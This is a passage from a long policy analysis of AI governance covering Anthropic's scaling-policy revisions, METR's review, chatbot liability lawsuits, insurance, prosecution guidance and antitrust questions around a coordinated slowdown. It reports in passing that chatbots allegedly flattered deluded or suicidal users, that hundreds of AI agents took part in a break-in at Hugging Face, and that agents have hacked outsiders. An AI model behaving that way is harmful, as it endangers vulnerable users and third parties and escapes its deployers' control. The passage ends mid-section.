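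METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the same work, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR could make its doubts public, but Anthropic still decided whether a model crossed the threshold. Days later it released Mythos 5.2 and decided that this model did not. The blogger thezvi objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company could not be confident of this after METR's findings. The comparison is imperfect because METR's headline estimate concerned a different internal model, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close in capability.

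The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also list an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. The update may be an improvement, but an evaluator who checks a company against its own rules needs those rules to stay the same for a while.

### When a company rewrites its promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed in more basic ways. The 2023 version set out numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the last, and Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having fully defined ASL-4. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that it had defined the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4, but it had not published the detailed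 warning-sign tests it originally promised. The policy's main version history omitted the dropped commitment, although a marked-up document linked from the same page showed it.

In February 2026, version 3.0 went much further by dropping Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei has since defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argues that the company influences others most when it is at the frontier.

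Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise to stop would apply in almost any situation that called for keeping it. The company's argument is that if the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the less careful ones will set the pace of development. This has some force, but Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company.

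The new version offers more information in return. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of planned safety work and, every three to six months, a risk report. METR could not have written its reviews without those reports. Anthropic also requires senior leaders to approve major advances. But the company can change the policy at any time, and thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes it as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

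Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy. He says the framework contains nothing binding on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei defends this too on grounds of flexibility. California fines a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, so a company that keeps its more ambitious promises in another document lowers its legal risk. The public may then assume that the state enforces those promises.

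Companies could answer the competitive argument by each promising to slow down if the others do. Amodei called for a similar, coordinated slowdown in September, though competition law may limit what rivals can agree to. Evaluators inside each company would make the arrangement more credible, because no company would have to take a competitor's word.

A single company could also limit its own freedom to revise its framework by promising that any weaker version will apply only to models whose training starts after that version is published. Managers could then no longer loosen a rule because a finished model had failed to meet it, and an embedded evaluator could check the dates.

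## Liability, prosecution and insurance

People injured by a model can also sue its developer. Tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause, needs no new statute or regulator and can cover dangers that no legislator foresaw. But courts usually act only after the harm, so tort law makes AI safer only if developers expect to lose such cases and pay.

### What an injured person has to prove

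Most claims over accidents rest on negligence. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by being less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and thereby caused damage. Suppose a pharmacy builds an app on a developer's model, and the app recommends a fatal dose to a patient. Duty is probably the easiest part to prove, because courts generally expect companies to avoid injuring foreseeable users of their products. Duty is harder to prove when another person deliberately causes the harm. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026) describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. Courts also rarely recognise a duty to prevent purely financial losses, such as a shop's lost sales after an AI agent disables its supplier.

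Breach is hard to prove because the model's recommendation of the fatal dose came from billions of weights, so the family's lawyers can't point to a faulty line of code. They have to criticise how the developer chose its data, tested the model or monitored its use, and the company holds the records of those choices. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls this "an impossible burden". That slightly overstates the difficulty, since a court can order a company to hand over documents before trial, but the family still needs experts to interpret them.

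Causation is hard to prove because the pharmacy wrote instructions for the model, the patient worded the question, and the same question might have got a different answer a minute later. Developers also replace models quickly. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died after combining kratom, Xanax and alcohol, sued OpenAI in May 2026. OpenAI replied that he had used a version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. But his parents say ChatGPT refused to advise him on drugs until OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024. If they can prove this, it would suggest OpenAI already had a safer design.

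That would help most with a product liability claim, which concerns the safety of the product more than the seller's conduct. American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect, such as a missing bolt in one car, has little relevance to a model because every user gets the same weights. The second kind is an inadequate warning. The third is a design defect, which affects every copy, and in many states the injured person must describe a reasonable alternative design. It is hard to show that retraining a model would have prevented one bad answer without causing others. Lawyers have therefore concentrated on changes around the model that are easier to propose, such as ending conversations about suicide or checking users' ages.

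Developers also use contracts to move the cost to the businesses that deploy their models. One large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The patient never signed those terms and could still sue the developer, which might then demand reimbursement from the pharmacy. The pharmacy is poorly placed to prevent the next error, because it can't retrain the model.

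A California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The complaint in the Nelson case argues that a company is therefore liable once plaintiffs prove that its product harmed them. The law is narrower than that, since defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame the user.

### What the courts have decided

| Case | Alleged wrong | Main result |
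|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | A federal judge let product claims proceed in May 2025; the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| ChatGPT product liability cases | ChatGPT encouraged delusions and suicide | A San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026 |
| Lyons v. OpenAI | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | A federal judge let the suit continue in April 2026 |
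| Walters v. OpenAI | ChatGPT falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement | A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | A chatbot promised a discount that did not exist | A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger in 2024 |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Anthropic downloaded pirated books | Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion |

*Garcia* is the most important ruling so far on whether a chatbot is a product. The judge treated the Character.AI app as one because the claims concerned specific design features, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The ruling does not bind other courts, and it came early in the case, when the court assumed that the family's allegations were true. The parties then settled on confidential terms, which ended the case before an appeals court could review the ruling.

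In the San Francisco cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". If the court agreed, the families would lose their product liability claims but could still argue negligence. The families allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to please users even when they were deluded or suicidal, which they call its "sycophantic design".

OpenAI can draw on a 1991 case in which the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. A chatbot's advice on drug doses looks similar to a book's advice on mushrooms, but a chatbot can also remember a user's drug use and reply to his messages, and these features are easier to describe as product design.

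The First Amendment defence has had mixed results. Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. The judge allowed the company to assert its users' rights but declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Even if a court rules that such output is speech, the Constitution permits some liability for speech, including for defamation.

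Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, seems less promising as a defence for developers, because their own models write the answers. According to National Law Review, the defence is highly unlikely to succeed.

The Lyons ruling settles neither question. Judge Richard Seeborg decided only that the son's estate could sue in federal court while his mother's estate sued in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026).

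Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits against OpenAI in October, and another family blames ChatGPT for a plan to taper off epilepsy medication that ended in their daughter's death (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Some families want more than money. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, want children kept off ChatGPT until an independent party has verified its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Granting that request would put a judge in the role of a regulator, with much less technical help.

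The Anthropic settlement was large partly because copyright law sets a minimum award for each work, so the writers did not have to prove what each copy had cost them. People hurt by a chatbot have no guaranteed minimum and must prove their losses.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% chance of causing an accident that does $500 billion of damage, and the company can pay at most $100 billion. Society's expected loss is

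0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million

but the company's own expected loss is only

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

A safety measure that removed the risk for $300 million would be well worth it for society, but the company would lose $200 million by adopting it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Shareholders don't have to pay the damages that the company can't, because they can lose only what they invested. A high share price doesn't solve the problem either, because the accident that created the debt would also make the price collapse.

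Strict liability would make developers pay for harm without proof that they were careless, a rule the law already applies to people who use explosives. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, the law professor Weil (2024) argues that creators of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harm those models cause. The Future of Life Institute's model law would apply strict liability only to catastrophes, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The proposal would also void contracts that make customers reimburse the developer. Developers that publish a model's weights would stay liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, even if someone else had modified the model.

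Strict liability would help victims who can't prove a breach, but it would not change the $100 billion limit. In the example above, the company already expected to lose everything it had. Strict liability would matter most for accidents that cause between $1 billion and $100 billion in damage, which the company could still pay for.

Weil has also proposed punitive damages, awards above the victim's actual loss, for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The example leaves $400 million of expected loss that the company does not bear. If the same carelessness also creates a 2% chance of a minor accident, the extra award after a minor accident should be

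$400 million ÷ 0.02 = $20 billion

The company would then be liable for the full $500 million while it could still pay. The break-in at Hugging Face would be a natural test. According to the Institute for Law & AI, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack, but the direct damage seems to have been modest.

But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual loss. If cleaning up after a break-in cost $10 million, an award of $20 billion would be 2,000 times the loss. And nobody could sue if no one had suffered a loss.

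Compulsory insurance doesn't require waiting for a smaller accident. If the insurer judged the risk correctly, a developer that had to insure the missing $400 billion would pay a premium of at least $400 million, which it could lower by adopting the $300 million safety measure. American nuclear operators already buy private cover, and each must contribute to a shared fund of about $16 billion after a serious accident at any plant. A similar fund shared by five AI developers would have fewer contributors, though each would have good reason to worry about the others' safety.

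### How insurers have responded

No insurer sells anything close to $400 billion of cover. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said the largest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

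Insurers worry more about a fault in one widely used model leading to thousands of claims on the same day than about the size of any one claim. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. But an insurer whose customers all use the same three or four models can't assume, as a fire insurer can, that most of them won't have losses at once.

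Many ordinary policies still cover AI losses because nothing in them excludes such losses, but insurers have started to add exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* expects similar wording to spread to policies that protect directors. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", as quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. A clause that broad might exclude a claim over an email program's predictive text. Some customers may still win coverage by arguing that the wording is ambiguous.

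Insurers have not entirely withdrawn from covering AI. AIG told regulators that it had no plans to use its AI exclusions immediately. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to go elsewhere.

Supporters hope that insurers will act as private regulators by testing models and charging careless developers more. David Sacks has suggested that insurers could also strengthen the White House Accord. An insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover executives sued over a safety problem that staff had reported internally. That would push executives to fix problems, but it might also lead them to discourage written warnings. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that liability and insurance can substitute for safety regulation.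 Insurers need data on past losses to set prices, and there is no such data for the worst AI accidents.

### New liability rules in Europe and Congress

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts are still debating whether software counts as one. Member states must apply the directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Because developers replace their models often, it should soon cover most of those in use.

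Under the directive, an injured person must prove damage, a defect and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. If a company refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or causal link that is at least likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm. It can also make a developer liable for a defective model that another company has built into a product.

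Only individuals can claim under the directive, however, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face. It also doesn't cover defamation or discrimination. A separate proposal to make negligence claims over AI easier would have filled part of the gap, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. A developer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. The defence could matter a great deal for models that behave in ways their developers didn't expect.

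In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would also define AI systems as products. A business that deployed a model could win dismissal from a suit if the developer was available and solvent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. That would shift claims toward the company best able to prevent the harm. The CLAIM Act, a draft bill that Lori Trahan released on 7 October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by the developers' agents (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

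The SAFE AI Act would impose civil penalties for violations, according to the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. Such penalties normally go to the government, so they deter developers without compensating victims. It is therefore important to victims that a federal law preserve their right to sue under state law.

### What prosecutors will and will not do

On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) published guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies that develop or use AI. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the nine-page memo creates no new legal duties and states that the department will not be a "general regulator" of AI. The memo also does not require any particular test or record.

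Under the guidance, unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. Prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness, which generally means deliberately avoiding facts that one strongly suspects. This follows from existing law, since federal hacking offences generally require intent. If an agent breaks into a computer and no employee meant it to, prosecutors may have nobody to charge. Lack of intent becomes a weaker defence with each incident, because a developer that knows its agents have hacked outsiders can't easily claim that the next attack was unexpected.

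Companies should be ready to explain what they have authorised their AI to do, how they monitor it and how managers learn of incidents. Instructions to "follow the law" are not enough. A company may get credit for a serious compliance programme even if the programme fails, especially if it detects the problem in time and reports it. The memo also cites the White House Accord's call for internal controls. A company that ignored its promises under the accord would find it harder to persuade a prosecutor that it took compliance seriously.

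Under the department's general guidance, prosecutors were already asking companies how they managed AI risks, as National Law Review's *Building an AI Governance Program* shows. The new memo adds detail and a warning but does not extend criminal liability to developers who are merely careless.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and they failed to implement reasonable safeguards. Every frontier developer now has reason to know this, so most cases would depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. The threat of prison would also deter executives whose company could never pay for the damage. But executives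 might avoid asking questions whose answers could incriminate them. The Institute for Law & AI's proposals for California include a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would help address this.

### Liability, rules and safe harbours

Liability works best when the developer knows more than any official about how to prevent a harm, the victims can tell who hurt them, and the company can pay. These conditions often hold for a chatbot's bad medical advice but not for an engineered pandemic, because the victims might never trace it to a model and the damage would exceed any company's assets. Risks like this call for a regulator that can act before the harm occurs. Lawsuits still help where regulation is weak, since a family can sue a company that officials would prefer to leave alone.

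Developers reply that they shouldn't have to follow detailed safety rules and then pay anyway when something goes wrong. A safe harbour would protect those that comply. The RISE Act, a 2025 bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if they publish technical information about their models. Doctors and lawyers would remain liable for their own mistakes. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project tentatively endorsed the bill but said on X that a company could accept liability and keep its specifications secret.

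The value of a safe harbour depends on the rules a company must follow to qualify for it. In most negligence cases, complying with a regulation counts in a company's favour but is not a complete defence, because the regulation may set only a minimum standard. Making it a complete defence would be especially risky under laws like California's, because a developer that writes its own safety framework would set the limits of its own liability. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls for liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, to help enforce the other duties in a federal framework.

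A narrower version might work, in which a developer that passed a government test would be presumed to have taken reasonable care unless an injured person rebutted this with evidence. The developer would lose the presumption if it had hidden an incident or misled the testers. Companies would get some predictability in return for inspection, and claimants with good evidence could still win.

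## Competition law and public alternatives

A customer who dislikes a developer's prices or terms can switch to a rival if a good enough one exists. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, is meant to preserve that option. It applies to AI companies without any new statute, but it deals with power over a market, and some of what makes these companies powerful is never put on the market.

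### Four layers of the industry

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. For example, when someone asked ChatGPT for a joke in 2024, the application sent the request to an OpenAI model. The model ran in Microsoft's cloud, on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured.

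Chips are the most concentrated layer of the AI supply chain. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) found that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google accounted for about 30%, 20% and 13% of worldwide cloud spending in mid-2025, according to Synergy Research Group. Applications are much less concentrated, though most depend on a few companies' models.

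Regulators often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The three cloud companies contribute

30² + 20² + 13² = 1,469

The index for models can be roughly estimated from annualised revenue, which is $81 billion for Anthropic and $70 billion for OpenAI. Those two companies alone would put the index above 1,800 unless all the other developers together earned more than about $100 billion a year from models. The estimate is rough because the two companies count revenue differently and a regulator might define the market more broadly.

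### Sales and capability

These figures measure who makes the sales, which can differ from who has the most capable models. A model that a developer keeps for its own researchers has a market share of zero, even if it is the most powerful in the world. Hundreds of companies could also compete fiercely to sell applications built on three developers' models. Customers would get low prices, but those three developers would still control the underlying capability.

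Competition authorities have good tools for stopping a company from using a contract or a merger to shut out rivals, but few for dealing with a company that builds a better model and keeps it to itself, which is usually legal. The cost of training also keeps most rivals out without any misconduct. Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could raise.

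### What competition law can reach

US law allows a company to have a monopoly but prohibits it from gaining or keeping one by unfair means. Authorities can also block a merger that threatens competition, or challenge an exclusive contract that shuts rivals out. They often challenge tying too, in which a seller makes customers who want one product take another as well. In April 2025, a court found that Google had unlawfully tied two of its advertising products together. A similar AI case might involve a company that sold popular office software only with its own chatbot.

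Large technology companies can absorb a smaller developer without buying it by hiring its founders and most of its staff and paying to license its technology. Microsoft did this in 2024 with the start-up Inflection. No voting shares change hands in such deals, so the companies argue that they don't have to notify regulators. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains that the European Commission never reached a decision on the Inflection deal because of technical limits on its jurisdiction, while Britain's Competition and Markets Authority treated the hiring as a merger and cleared it. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency was examining whether companies should report such deals.

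### When a supplier owns part of its customer

Google competes with Anthropic, sells it computing capacity and owns part of it. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), when Anthropic went public in November 2026, Google bought about $10 billion more of its shares and the chip company Broadcom bought about $1 billion. Both bought their shares in a $26 billion private sale, as did five other companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. Afterwards, Google held 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon held 14.6%.

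The purchases are hard for competition authorities to deal with because the new shares carry no general vote. Merger rules mostly concern control, and American companies generally don't have to notify the government before buying non-voting shares. But a rival that owns non-voting shares still has different incentives from one that owns none. Suppose Google could win a customer from Anthropic who is worth $100 in profit to either company. Google would gain $100 but lose $13.40 through its shares, so it would still profit from competing, but by less.

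The supply contracts may matter more than the shares. They govern when Anthropic can draw on its suppliers' financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Broadcom can collect equipment payments from Anthropic, lend it the money for some of them, and now share in its profits. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't prove any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

Banning such investments could backfire. Anthropic had $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in the twelve months after September, and without its suppliers' money it might be a weaker competitor to Google. In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped a demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, citing possible unintended consequences. The CMA had looked at Google's and Amazon's earlier investments in Anthropic and found that it had no jurisdiction over either.

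Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, and now also has shares in OpenAI's main rival. A regulator who reviews each investment separately could miss how much the same few suppliers profit whichever developer wins.

### Where the main cases stand

| Case or inquiry | Issue | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States v. Google (search) | Illegal monopoly in online search | Limits on conduct, no break-up; both sides have appealed |
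| United States v. Google (advertising) | Monopoly and tying in advertising technology | Limits on conduct since September, with six years of oversight; Google plans to appeal |
| X and xAI v. Apple and OpenAI | Exclusive place for ChatGPT on the iPhone | Claims against Apple resolved in September; case against OpenAI continues |
| Buist v. Anthropic | Alleged agreement to slow AI development | Filed on 18 September |
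| FTC inquiry into hiring deals | Whether companies must report them | No enforcement action |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Duties for dominant virtual assistants | No assistant designated |

The Google cases show how slow and cautious antitrust enforcement can be. The Justice Department brought the advertising case in January 2023, and the judge announced remedies more than three and a half years later. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), she refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange and instead ordered it to work with rivals' tools and let publishers export their data. The remedies in the search case affect AI directly because they bar Google from exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app.

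Elon Musk's companies sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025. They alleged that an exclusive deal had made ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone and given OpenAI many user prompts that competitors could not get. They also accused Apple of pushing rival chatbots down its App Store rankings, which Apple denied. MacTech's *Federal judge blocks Elon Musk’s ridiculous lawsuit against Apple* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge refused to give the plaintiffs OpenAI's source code, finding it irrelevant to their claims. The plaintiffs then dropped their claims against Apple without disclosing any terms, as Constantin (2026) reports in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims*. The court has also kept the settlement terms from OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*, so OpenAI must prepare for trial without knowing them.

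The European Union can impose duties before anyone proves an abuse. Its Digital Markets Act lists virtual assistants among the services it can regulate, but the Commission must first designate a particular assistant, and Constantin notes that the Commission has not yet designated any. The act's record on phones suggests that designation alone would not be enough. Mayer Brown reports that 56 formal requests to make one mobile platform work with other companies' products had produced no working technical solution.

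### The antimonopoly programme

Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to rely less on lawsuits and more on rules set in advance, like those for railways and telephone networks. Their first group of tools is utility-style duties, which might require a cloud company to serve every developer on the same terms, charge regulated prices, and make it easy to move to a competitor. Anthropic could then rent capacity from Google without worrying that Gemini's engineers would get the next chips first.

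Structural separation goes further by stopping a company from operating in two layers. If the rule covered clouds and models, Google would have to choose between developing Gemini and renting computers to Gemini's rivals. That would remove the conflict of interest, whereas a duty of equal treatment only limits how the company can act on it. Separation would also lose some benefits, since a company that designs chips and models together can fit each to the other. The third tool is a public option, a service the government provides alongside private ones, such as computing capacity sold at cost.

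The two law professors argue that AI's layers are fairly stable, in response to the common objection that AI changes too fast to regulate. So far they seem right about the layers, but the companies within them have changed quickly. A rule written for the leading developer of 2024 could have missed Anthropic. A duty on every large cloud provider would stay useful for longer. Regulated prices would be harder to get right because officials would have to track the cost of each new generation of chips.

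These tools would mainly give customers and smaller companies better terms and make it harder for one company to control what everyone else can build, but none of them tests whether a model is dangerous.

### A public research commons

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, argues for a public alternative in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He wants universities, companies, governments and philanthropists to fund a research commons with frontier-scale computing, so that scientists can work on the most advanced systems without joining a private laboratory. He compares this to the internet, whose open protocols let people build businesses without asking a telephone company for permission.

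One of Konwinski's examples is an Anthropic policy that could silently make a product's answers worse when a user appeared to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that the decision was its to make.

The obvious difficulty with a commons is funding. In 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres, about a third of what Anthropic must pay its suppliers in a single year. Konwinski concedes that a commons could not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes that its researchers would respond to scarcity by finding methods the companies overlook. A commons could also do useful work without training the largest models, such as independently testing companies' models.

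Belfield proposes a more centralised public alternative, in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models with companies at a few heavily secured facilities. He argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than a project led by a technology company or a single country. But no comparable project would exist to expose its mistakes, and the governments regulating it would also sponsor it. A commons spreads expertise more widely and gives officials less direct control over AI.

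### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Competition lowers prices and gives customers alternatives, which allowed the Pentagon to replace Claude. It can also put cautious developers at a disadvantage, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to stop development even if competitors continued. In 2023 an open letter with tens of thousands of signatures asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but none did.

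An agreement would solve that problem, but it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements between competitors to limit output usually fall into the per se category, and a promise not to develop or release models closely resembles one.

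Safety may be a poor defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A judge might be more sympathetic to a pause in AI development that prevented a catastrophe, but few company lawyers would want to take the risk, since a losing defendant pays private plaintiffs three times their losses.

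The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how the companies arrange it. If each decides independently to stop when a model fails a safety test, there is no agreement to challenge. A formal pact among the companies is the riskiest arrangement. Separate contracts with the same auditor, who tests the models and tells developers when to stop, are easier to defend, but one company's failed test can still affect another's output. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties for leaving, also help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

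Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), accusing them in *Buist v. Anthropic* of agreeing to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. Amodei had written that some coordination might need a waiver of antitrust law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

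Lehane's statement is the most damaging, because companies don't form an agreement by separately saying that they favour a slowdown. But talks about safety don't prove an agreement on pace either, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models four days after the suit. The plaintiffs must also show that the alleged pact harmed them. Judge Rita Lin recently dismissed a consumer suit over Google's search deals because the plaintiffs had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. Subscribers would have similar difficulty proving what better chatbot they would otherwise have had.

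### Exemptions and clearances

Amodei asked for government mediation or a waiver covering some forms of coordination. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a broader request, in which companies approached Congress and regulators about an exemption for a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had not enacted any exemption by the time the consumers sued.

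Officials were unimpressed. Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new rivals. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered the laboratories a meeting. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes structured safety talks instead.

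The companies have several options short of an exemption:

- **Business review letters.** A company describes a plan to the Justice Department, which replies whether it intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions.
- **Agency guidance.** A 2014 statement reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats. Similar guidance could cover jailbreaks and dangerous incidents.
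- **Joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for qualifying joint ventures and can limit damages to actual losses, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that its protection is only partial.

Federal agencies use letters and guidance to tell companies what they intend to do, but these don't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Companies also can't rely on informal encouragement from the White House. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the price-fixing convictions of oil companies and held that tacit approval by officials would not have protected them.

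The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began work on replacements in February 2026. Most of the panel of antitrust experts consulted in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that kept competitors out.

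A statute that required developers to slow down would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Companies may also lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules. The waiting period that Amodei proposed would therefore be much safer legally as an act of Congress than as an agreement among chief executives, and Congress could apply it to developers that would never have joined an agreement.

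### Whether more developers would mean more danger

Some people who worry about AI accidents would rather have fewer frontier developers. If each of *n* developers has an independent chance *p* of causing a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is set at 2% for illustration, the total chance is about 10% with five developers and about 33% with twenty. To keep the total at 10%, each of the twenty would have to be roughly four times safer. Inspectors would also have more companies to watch. Belfield considers it an advantage that regulators can concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies.

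However, the formula treats *p* as fixed, even though *p* depends on who can study a developer's systems. Konwinski argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could find and correct mistakes, which is harder when only a company's own staff can study its systems. The formula also leaves out deliberate abuse, which is worse when users and governments have no other developer to turn to.

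Many measures against concentration would not add frontier developers. Requiring cloud companies to treat developers equally would mostly help existing developers, although cheaper access could let a few more reach the frontier. Outside researchers could study the most capable models at secure sites without taking copies away. More people could then notice a dangerous flaw, and regulators would still have the same few companies to inspect.

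## Boards, trusts and shareholders

Every company that builds frontier models has a board of directors that can replace the chief executive or refuse to release a model. Whether a board would do so depends on its directors' legal duties and on who can remove them. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to give power over the board to people who don't profit from the company. OpenAI's board first used its power against the chief executive in 2023, when it fired Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within five days.

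### What directors owe, and to whom

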